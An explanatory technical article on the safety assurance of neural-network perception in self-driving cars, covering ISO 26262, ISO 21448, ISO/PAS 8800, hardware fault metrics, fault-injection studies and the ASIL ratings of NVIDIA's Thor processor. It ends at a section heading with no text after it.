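# Safety assurance of AI perception in self-driving cars with high-throughput onboard computers

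## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and which standards apply

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. The ADS must determine where the road runs, what else is on it and how those things move. It does this with sensors and neural networks, which are models trained on recorded examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. Learned perception is the use of these models to detect, classify and track the car's surroundings.

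Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. For brakes and airbags, engineers mostly ask whether a part might break and whether the software might depart from its specification. Those questions are not enough for learned perception, because a network can overlook a pedestrian even when the hardware works and the code does what its author intended. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of why engineers train networks to recognize them.

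The importance of perception varies with the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, defined six levels. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reproduces them (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
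| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. At Level 2, a human is still supposed to catch perception mistakes, but from Level 3 up, nobody is watching the road while the system drives. The last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed the system for. ISO includes the car's computing capability in those conditions, so a car that loses some of its processing power may leave its ODD even if the road hasn't changed.

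### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A Level 4 car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, on a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves the system about 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to detect the pedestrian and decide what to do.

Three kinds of sensor detect the person. A camera captures perhaps 30 detailed colour images a second but does not measure distance directly. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark, but a human body reflects radio waves weakly and its outline is coarse. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points accurate to centimetres, but the points are sparser at greater distances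 and less reliable in fog.

The next step is detection. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) divides perception into a low level, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes from raw sensor data, and a high level, which assembles them into objects and scenes. Convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, perform much of the low-level perception. For our pedestrian, the detection output is a box around the figure, a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score, say 0.83.

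Engineers set a threshold on each detection's confidence score, and the automated driving system (ADS) discards detections below it. A missed detection is a real object that the system does not report, and a false detection is a reported object that is not there. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones. A missed detection can lead to a pedestrian's death, while a false one can make the car brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.

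Sensor fusion combines what the sensors deliver into one estimate. Some designs merge the raw data before detection. Others keep a separate channel for each sensor, meaning a path from sensor to detection that engineers can assess by itself, and merge the detections afterwards. A textbook way to merge two distance estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

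If the camera channel puts the pedestrian at 42 metres with a standard deviation of 3, and radar at 39 metres with a standard deviation of 1, the fused distance is 39.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.95, slightly more precise than either alone. The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. When a single cause such as heavy rain degrades both sensors, the calculated standard deviation is too small. Fusion also needs rules for deciding which detections belong to the same object and what to do when one channel reports a pedestrian and another reports nothing. ISO lists weak "heuristics used for fusion" among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour in a system without faults.

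Tracking links detections over time. The tracker predicts where the pedestrian should be in the next image, compares that with the new detection and corrects its estimate of position and speed. The prediction covers short gaps in detection, but many trackers need several consistent detections before they treat an object as real. At 30 images a second, losing 15 images takes up half a second, or 7 of the 26 metres.

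Finally, a planner uses the list of tracked objects to predict the pedestrian's path, checks it against the car's own, and brakes if the two meet. If the pedestrian is missing from that list, the planner will not brake for them, even if its software is correct.

### What TOPS measures

The car has to do all of this many times a second, so it needs a powerful onboard computer. Chipmakers rate these computers in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), which is the peak arithmetic rate at a stated number precision. Suppose a detection network needs 500 billion operations to process one image. Eight cameras at 30 images a second each produce 240 images a second, so the network needs 120 TOPS, or 12% of the peak of a 1,000-TOPS processor.

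Only part of the remaining 88% is spare, because a peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. In practice, units wait for data from memory, some network layers are the wrong shape to fill them, other programs use the same memory, and heat may force the chip to slow down. If the processor sustains 30% of its peak on this network, the same load uses 40% of the capacity actually available. A chip can also usually do more operations a second on 4-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones, so a peak quoted for 4-bit numbers is a poor guide to the speed of a network that needs 8-bit ones. Throughput is also separate from delay. A computer may finish 240 images a second and still take a tenth of a second over each, during which our car travels 1.4 metres.

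Neither the peak rate nor the sustained rate measures correctness, because a network that misses a pedestrian performs about as many operations as one that detects them. Extra TOPS let engineers run larger networks or process more images, which may improve detection, but only detection tests can show whether it has improved. Too little computing power is also a hazard, and ISO gives "limited calculation performance" as an example of a technical limit that can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

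### Three ways to miss the same pedestrian

A self-driving car might fail to brake because a stray particle flipped a bit in the memory that holds the neural network's output. The bit flip is a random hardware fault, which is a physical failure that engineers can't predict individually, though they can estimate how often such failures happen.

A perception system might fail because a programmer attached the wrong timestamp to one camera's images, making the fused position of every object off by a metre whenever the car turns. This is a systematic fault, a defect of design or process that recurs under the same conditions in every car with that software.

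Or it might fail because the training images contained few people with large umbrellas at dusk, so the network gives this person a score of only 0.3. This weakness is a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm without any fault. The umbrella at dusk is its triggering condition. ISO gives an example of the opposite error, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in front and brakes.

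ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers random and systematic faults. Its scope is "malfunctioning behaviour", and its software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies.

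The line between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, since a poorly chosen training set is also a development defect. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and covers deviations from that function. That assumption is in doubt for a pedestrian detector.

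The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements and covers all three kinds of failure where they arise in those elements. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), the trained model and the AI system around it come under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary pre-processing code stays under ISO 26262 even if it sits inside the AI system. The paper's example, a network that estimates a battery's charge, needed only those two documents. A function with cameras, radar or lidar also needs ISO 21448, so the pedestrian detector falls under all three.

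### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Under ISO 26262 a development team lists the ways in which a malfunction could endanger people and rates each hazardous event on three scales, which Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, set out in full:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high). It concerns how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, not how often the malfunction occurs.
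- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together, the three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). If severity and controllability are both above zero, the level follows from the sum of the three digits: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary good practice is enough.

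If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city, severity is S3 and exposure is E4. With no driver to step in, controllability is C3, which gives a rating of ASIL D. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, controllability would be C2 and the rating would be ASIL C. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to raise the ASIL of some systems for this reason.

For a higher ASIL, ISO 26262 requires more rigorous design, review and testing, and sets tighter targets for hardware failure rates. An ASIL does not limit how many pedestrians a detector may miss, and a component with no ASIL can still be dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways that perception software has judged suitable. If the software wrongly approves a road, drivers let go of the wheel where they still need to steer. In their malfunction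 analysis, they rated this event QM (no ASIL) because the driver remains responsible. In their SOTIF analysis, they rated the same event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever both ratings are above zero, even if exposure is low.

The example is hypothetical. It rests on an assumption, made for illustration, that the remaining risk was too high, and it includes no measured error rate. It still shows that a QM rating is not evidence that a perception component is harmless.

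The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, is currently in force. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. A third edition is at the working-draft stage. The comment period on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026, and the draft scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still excludes nominal performance. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL did not expect the third edition to be published before 2027.

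### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight; tests show that the car stops | Low sun behind a pedestrian blinds the camera; tests have shown it |
| **Unknown** | An untested situation that the car would handle well | A situation nobody has thought of, in which the car would not stop |

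Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving a sensor or an algorithm, restricting the function (no driving into low sun, for example), or handing control to a human where there is one. Then they test the known scenarios again. The unknown hazardous area is harder to shrink because nobody can list the scenarios in it. Developers look for them in long drives on real roads, and each one they find becomes a known scenario. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), ISO 21448 asks for evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets an acceptance criterion fixed in advance. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures, and the criterion sets how much of it is tolerable.

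They work through an example from the annexes of ISO 21448, emergency braking that fires for no reason. Such braking can cause a collision from behind or throw passengers off their feet. The criterion is that it must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics supply the benchmark,

B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and B is the average distance between two of them. ISO suggests a high estimate for M and a low one for A, which lengthens B and makes the test stricter.

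To work out how far a test fleet must drive, ISO's example assumes that false brakings occur independently at a constant average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the true average distance between them were only B, the chance of driving a distance τ without one would be e^(−τ/B), which falls to 5% at τ ≈ 3B. So if humans cause one rear-end collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the fleet has to drive three million kilometres without a false braking. If the benchmark is fatal crashes instead, B is hundreds of millions of kilometres and the test becomes impractical. A retrained network is arguably a new system, too, so the full distance would have to be driven again.

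Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, reviewed the known ways to reduce this driving and found that all had gaps or serious shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much test driving as current Level 2 systems. Their formula does not support this. The suggestion reflects how much test driving is feasible for developers, and the rest of the confidence has to come from simulation, analysis of the design, and monitoring after release, which ISO 21448 also requires.

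ISO 21448 is in its first edition, published in June 2022. ISO marked it for revision on 14 October 2025, and a second edition in development, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, will replace it.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned models

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It sets no required detection rate for pedestrians. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document instead offers principles for each project to build its own safety argument, and a lifecycle that runs from safety requirements and data through testing to operation on the road. It focuses on machine learning in general and, according to its scope, does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks,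 which car perception mostly uses.

Much of that may change, because ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026. It has abandoned drafts for a two-part version, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a planned full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and *Part 2* general requirements, with later parts refining these for specific methods such as machine learning. The German standards institute DIN lists two companion projects that began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second is more relevant to anyone who wants to compare two detectors on a common scale.

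### Safety cases, and the force of a standard

Because there is no pass mark to meet, a developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its main claim might be that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians in its ODD. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the detector finds pedestrians at the required distance and that no single hardware fault can disable both the camera and the radar. Test results, analyses and field data support these narrower claims. A critic can dispute the evidence, or accept it and deny that the claim follows from it.

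UL 4600 is one of two documents that centre on this approach for automated driving. It dates from 2020, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the March 2023 edition, which is still the most recent. The standard applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, prescribes no technology, and relies on both self-assessment and independent assessment. It sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

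ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, verification, validation and operation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It replaced a 2020 technical report. It describes a layered safety case, and an annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO exempts any automated driving system that was in operation or under development before the document was published in April 2025, which includes every robotaxi design already carrying passengers by then. ISO marked this document, too, for revision in December 2025.

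Unless a law or a contract requires one of these standards, a company may follow all of it, part of it or none of it. A carmaker can require ISO 26262 in its supplier contracts, and a regulator can cite a standard in a rule. Governments have also begun to write their own binding rules for automated driving, including UN Regulation 185 and China's GB 44721.

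## NVIDIA's Thor processor: what its safety ratings cover

Thor is NVIDIA's current processor for automated driving. It is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor (GPU), several accelerators and the memory controllers on a single chip. The GPU does most of the neural-network arithmetic because it can perform thousands of multiplications at once. In the specifications of the DRIVE AGX Thor development kit, NVIDIA (2025) lists a peak of 1,000 TOPS on 8-bit integers (INT8) and 2,000 TOPS on 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4). The previous chip, Orin, reaches 254 INT8 TOPS.

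ASIL D appears often among Thor's safety ratings, but it applies to only some parts of the product.

### Which part has which rating

| Part | ISO 26262 rating | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Process by which NVIDIA designed the chip | ASIL D | NVIDIA |
| DriveOS 6.0, the previous operating system | ASIL D | TÜV SÜD, a German testing company |
| DriveOS 7, the operating system on Thor | ASIL D as a target | NVIDIA |
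| Thor chip, random hardware faults | ASIL B | NVIDIA |
| Hyperion, a robotaxi platform with two Thor chips | ASIL D | NVIDIA |

The ratings for the design process and the chip come from NVIDIA's June 2026 safety brief on IGX Thor, a version of the platform for robots and industrial machines. The process rating covers only systematic faults. The brief rates Thor at only ASIL B for random hardware faults.

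The car version very probably has the same split, because Orin had it. According to NVIDIA's report on autonomous-vehicle safety, TÜV SÜD found that Orin met ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones.

The status of Thor's operating system, DriveOS 7, is less settled. The public record supports the claim that NVIDIA designed it for ASIL D, but does not yet show that anyone has certified it. TÜV SÜD certified the earlier DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D. When the Thor kit went on sale in 2025, NVIDIA told developers that DriveOS 7 was "targeting" ASIL D, while NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin*, a blog post for a wider audience, said that Thor "meets" the requirements of ISO 26262. The December 2025 specifications describe DriveOS as "safety certifiable". NVIDIA's list of outside certificates includes DriveOS 6.0 but not DriveOS 7, though the list may be out of date, since the report it appears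 in still presents Thor as the next generation. Security evaluators were still working on the older system this year. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) covers a version of DriveOS 6.

NVIDIA claims on its robotaxi page that the Hyperion platform's redundant computers, sensors and safety mechanisms meet all ASIL D requirements, but it doesn't name an outside assessor there. What ISO 26262 measures explains how a platform could reach ASIL D with ASIL B chips.

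### The hardware targets

ISO 26262's hardware volume, *Part 5* (2018), sets three numerical targets. Engineers first estimate how often each hardware part will fail, measured in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Then they work out which failures would break a safety goal, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path".

The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that cannot break the goal by itself, usually because some mechanism catches the fault:

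single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that break the goal directly) / (total rate of safety-related faults)

The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm until a second fault occurs. The usual example is a broken error detector, which nobody notices until there is an error to detect. The metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from these hidden faults. The third target limits the average rate at which random hardware failures break the safety goal.

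| Target | ASIL B | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 90% |
| Failures that break the safety goal | below 10⁻⁷ an hour | below 10⁻⁸ an hour |

For ASIL B the standard recommends these values, and for ASIL D it requires them.

If a chip has safety-related faults at a rate of 1,000 FIT (an invented figure), up to 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ an hour) can violate the safety goal directly at 90% coverage, and up to 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ an hour) at 99%. The hourly limit applies to everything involved in the safety goal, including sensors, wiring and brake controllers, so in practice the chip may use only part of it.

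These rates matter more in a large fleet. If 4,488 cars each drive ten hours a day, the fleet drives about 16.4 million hours a year. It would have about 0.16 such failures a year, or one every six years, at a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, and about 1.6 a year at 10⁻⁷. Few of these would end in a crash, since a car that briefly cannot brake for pedestrians usually has none in front of it.

### How two ASIL B chips can serve an ASIL D platform

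If two chips each have an undetected dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing this way during a ten-hour day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is one in a trillion, or roughly 10⁻¹³ an hour, which is far below the ASIL D limit. ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent channels with lower ratings, but the whole system must still meet the ASIL D numerical targets.

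In this calculation, whether the chips fail independently matters more than how reliable each one is. If 5% of dangerous failures disable both chips, for example through a fault in a shared power supply, the joint failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. This is 50,000 times the rate for independent failures and half the ASIL D limit. The car also needs a way to decide which chip's output to use when the two differ.

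Redundancy also keeps a car under control after one computer fails. If a Level 2 car detects a fault in its only computer, it can hand control to the driver. A Level 4 car has to keep driving until it can stop safely, so it needs another working computer even if the first one detects every fault.

NVIDIA's two ratings are compatible because the ASIL B rating covers faults in one chip, while the ASIL D claim covers an arrangement of two chips and other parts. Whether a particular car achieves ASIL D depends on its wiring, power supply and software, which its manufacturer has to analyse. NVIDIA supplies a safety manual for IGX and an analysis of the hardware's failure modes to support this work. A second chip does not protect against the model's errors, because two chips running the same network on the same images will miss the same pedestrians. NVIDIA addresses this by running different driving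 software in parallel.

### How the hardware catches its own faults

The most common protection is error-correcting memory. A typical code stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, and each check bit records whether a particular set of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the chip flips it back. If two have flipped, the pattern matches no single bit, so the chip reports an uncorrectable error. Three or more flips can go unnoticed. The code protects data while they are in memory, but it cannot detect a multiplication that went wrong before the chip stored the result.

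Lockstep cores detect errors in calculation. Two processor cores run the same instructions, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. One core often runs a few clock cycles behind the other so that a brief voltage dip does not affect both at the same step. Because lockstep doubles the hardware, chip designers mostly use it for small safety processors rather than large GPUs.

Self-tests detect permanent damage. In NVIDIA's in-system test, like other self-tests, the hardware feeds known patterns through its own circuits and compares the responses with the correct ones. This also detects latent faults, such as a comparator that no longer works. The test cannot detect a bit that flips once and leaves no damage, and if a circuit breaks just after a test, the self-test won't detect it until the next run.

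To act on the alarms, Thor has a "functional safety island", a group of redundant processors with their own memory, power rail and clocks. It collects error signals and checks for regular "heartbeat" messages from the other parts. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board (a Renesas U2A16 in the DRIVE kit) can respond even if the whole SoC fails. Heartbeats show that a program is still running, but a detector can miss a pedestrian and still send them on time.

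Software can add two further checks. The first is repeated inference, in which the computer runs the network twice on the same image and compares the results. A brief fault is unlikely to affect both runs in the same way, but a permanent one may, unless the second run uses different circuits. Running everything twice also halves the computer's effective capacity.

The second check is a checksum on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a network's arithmetic. Let

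A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is C = [19 22; 43 50]. To check it, first add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. These must equal the row sums of C, and they do: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

Suppose a bit flips and turns the 22 into 30. The first row of C then sums to 49 instead of 41, which reveals an error of 8 in that row. The second column sums to 80 instead of 72, so the error is in that column. The computer can correct it by subtracting 8 from the entry where the row and column cross. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the row check needs about 50 million operations, compared with 69 billion multiplications for the product. It does not detect two errors in the same row that cancel out. It also misses a weight that was wrong before the check began,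 unless engineers calculated the sums for B in advance.

The check is exact with integers. Floating-point arithmetic involves rounding, so the two sums differ slightly even on perfect hardware, and engineers need a tolerance. They calculate the classical tolerance by multiplying the number of terms in each sum by the relative rounding error, and it is valid only if the product is at most 0.01. The product is about 32 for 4,096 terms in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI.

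Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured a tolerance instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and extrapolated to a threshold that healthy hardware should exceed once in a million multiplications. When he then flipped bits in the products, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips (76%) in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude. It therefore failed his test, because he had set a pass mark of 90% for exponent flips before collecting any data. It also caught none of 600 samples with flips in the three lowest bits, each of which changed a value by 0.4% to 3%.

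A rate of one false alarm per million matrix multiplications is too high for every alarm to trigger an emergency stop. A network with 100 matrix multiplications that runs 30 times a second performs a million of them in five and a half minutes. The sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the calculation and act only if the error persists. *Calibrating the Checksum* covers only a data-centre GPU and one number format, and it does not measure how often faults occur.

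### What happens when researchers inject faults

Serious hardware faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them deliberately. The most important outcome is silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without any sign of an error.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested complete driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. They assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, so they flipped random single bits in the processor's other storage. In 5,000 experiments, 1.93% of the injections silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, 7.35% crashed or froze the computer, and none created a safety hazard.

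The researchers give three reasons for this resilience. The systems recalculated their outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. Fusion and control algorithms smoothed out sudden jumps, and in many scenes the car had nothing nearby to hit.

They then used a statistical model of how errors spread through the software to search for faults that would turn a positive safety margin negative. They defined this margin as the distance the car could travel without a collision minus its stopping distance. From 98,400 candidates, the search picked out 561 in under four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards when the researchers injected them. In one case, another car cut in and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2, and at that moment the fault raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6.

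The candidates replaced whole outputs with extreme values, not values produced by realistic bit flips, so 460 is not an estimate of how often hardware causes hazards. The hazards were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes, which explains why random injection rarely finds them. Even with zero hazards in 5,000 trials, the true share could still be as high as 0.06%.

The effects of random and selected faults differ just as sharply in newer models. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, 300 random bit flips did no harm, while three chosen ones reduced task success from 88% to zero. An attacker could target those three bits, but a stray particle is very unlikely to hit them, so the result is more relevant to security than to random hardware faults.

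In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran a driving system's software on NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier and Orin computers, connected these to a driving simulator, and flipped one, three or five bits in the perception, planning or control software. Faults in perception did the least damage and faults in control the most. A wrong detection still passes through tracking and planning, where later images can correct it, but a wrong control command goes straight to the wheels or brakes.

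The main weakness of these experiments is that real hardware faults often look different. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, mostly from NVIDIA, simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. They fixed single points in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 in a freeze or an error that the hardware reported. Nearly half of the faults that had any effect therefore gave no warning.

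Of about 600 million corrupted values, only 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", the errors easiest for software to detect. Another 50.68% were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks.

A block of zeros could be worse for a pedestrian detector than a few wild values. If the zeros are confidence scores, the detector detects no pedestrians. Because the fault is permanent, the next image may not correct the error, so the recovery that Jha and colleagues saw after brief faults may not occur.

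The blocks of zeros that Tung and colleagues found should often produce large errors in checksums. But the bit flips they found were most common in the lowest bits, where Khosla's check caught nothing. Khosla cites a test by Ma and colleagues (2025) on real faulty data-centre machines, in which a checksum failed to flag 14 of 15. Nobody has published a comparable study of Thor. For now, checksums are a low-overhead first filter, and an ASIL D argument also needs other protection.

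### Late results and shared memory

A fault-free chip can still deliver a correct detection too late. Thor's peak INT8 rate is almost four times Orin's, but its memory bandwidth is only a third higher, at 273 gigabytes a second compared with 205. To keep its INT8 units fully busy, Thor has to perform about 3,700 operations for every byte moved to or from memory, compared with about 1,200 for Orin. A network that performs fewer operations per byte will be limited by memory bandwidth, which every program on the chip shares.

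Many such programs may run on Thor, because NVIDIA sells it as one computer for both driving and the cockpit, and provides software to run language models on it for conversation with passengers. Suppose that a perception network moves 6 gigabytes for each set of camera images. If no other program uses the memory, the network needs at least 22 milliseconds, which fits into the 33 milliseconds between images at 30 a second. If a voice assistant uses 40% of the memory bandwidth, the network needs at least 37 milliseconds and misses its deadline, a failure that a laboratory test of the network alone would not reveal.

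Yuan and Kurdahi measured how late camera images affect driving in their simulator setup. They delayed the images' time stamps, and the system treated any image that arrived too late as lost. The car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when 1% of images were lost, 74% at 5%, and 55% at 10%. Following another vehicle was much easier, with 94% success even when 10% of images were lost. The cameras delivered ten images a second, so each lost image left a gap of a tenth of a second. Because Yuan and Kurdahi imposed the delays themselves, their results show how late images affect driving but not how often competition for memory would make images late.

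ISO 26262 requires "freedom from interference" in such cases, which means that a failure in one program must not cause another to violate a safety requirement. NVIDIA lists support for this in the IGX brief. A hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, can stop the voice assistant from overwriting the perception network's data. Engineers must also limit how much memory bandwidth the assistant can use and measure the network's slowest runs under the heaviest load, rather than its average speed, because a single late result may be the one that shows a pedestrian.

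### Smaller numbers and rewritten networks

Developers usually train networks with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. To get the speeds that NVIDIA advertises for Thor, they have to convert the network to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which is called quantization. A simple version rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, with the spacing set by the largest weight in the layer. If the weights run from −1 to 1, an 8-bit integer allows 127 steps on each side of zero and a 4-bit integer allows 7. A weight of 0.05 then becomes 0.047 in 8 bits, but in 4 bits it rounds to zero, which removes the connection.

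Newer methods give each small block of weights its own scale. If the largest weight in the block is 0.12, the same 4-bit integer stores 0.05 as 0.051. NVIDIA describes the accuracy loss from its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, as minimal.

Average accuracy can be too coarse a measure for safety, because quantization can change which pedestrians a detector misses without changing how many. Suppose that a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test set both before and after quantization. The quantized version might find 40 people that the original missed but miss 40 others who are all far away at night. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a person whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears from the output. Evidence from the original network therefore does not automatically apply to the quantized version, so developers need to test that version and compare the misses one by one.

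NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, makes further changes when it turns a trained network into a program for a particular chip. It merges layers, selects the fastest routine for each operation and may reorder additions. The order can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 when the subtraction is done first.

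Such differences are usually tiny, but *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) describes a large one. PixOOD marks parts of a road image that do not resemble anything in its training data, so it could serve as a safety monitor for other networks. On a Jetson AGX Orin it processed 16.1 images a second, short of the target of 25, so its developers compiled it with TensorRT. A merged routine that handled the network's attention step in 16-bit numbers became unstable. The cosine similarity between its output and the original network's output was near zero, where 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction. The problem did not occur on a desktop GPU, and the developers had to change how they exported the network.

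No part of that computer was broken, so error-correcting memory, lockstep and self-tests would have detected nothing. Tests on the desktop machine would have passed. Under ISO 26262, the error was a systematic fault. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires developers to compare a model's behaviour on the development hardware with its behaviour on the target hardware.

### China's chip standard, and what remains for the carmaker

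ISO 26262 covers all electronic systems in a car. China now has a standard specifically for chips that run automated driving, such as Thor. The standard, QC/T 1278-2026, was one of ten automotive chip standards published in the first half of 2026, and the "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports in *China Publishes 10 Important Standards on Automotive Chips in Q1&Q2, 2026* (2026) that the standard's requirements and tests focus on real-time performance and safety, but does not list the individual tests or their pass marks.

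A separate standard, QC/T 1293-2026, covers cockpit chips, including the problem of running many tasks at once. A chip that does both jobs, as Thor can, arguably needs both sets of tests. Five further Chinese automotive chip certification standards took effect on 1 October 2026, and AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China introduces 5 automotive chip certification standards for 2026* lists computing-chip testing among their subjects.

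A test of real-time performance is more useful to a carmaker than a peak TOPS figure. But it still tests only the chip, and the carmaker will quantize and compile its own network and run it beside other programs. A good chip rating supports only the claim that random hardware faults will rarely change that network's output without being detected. It is not evidence that the output was correct before any fault. NVIDIA makes the same distinction in its safety report, where it places the failure to detect a pedestrian under ISO 21448.

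In the fleet of 4,488 cars, moving from the ASIL B limit to the ASIL D limit would prevent about 1.5 dangerous hardware failures a year. If the perception model overlooked a pedestrian in the car's path once in every 100,000 hours of driving (a hypothetical rate), the fleet would have 164 such misses a year even if no chip failed.

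## A stop-sign detector taken through ISO/PAS 8800

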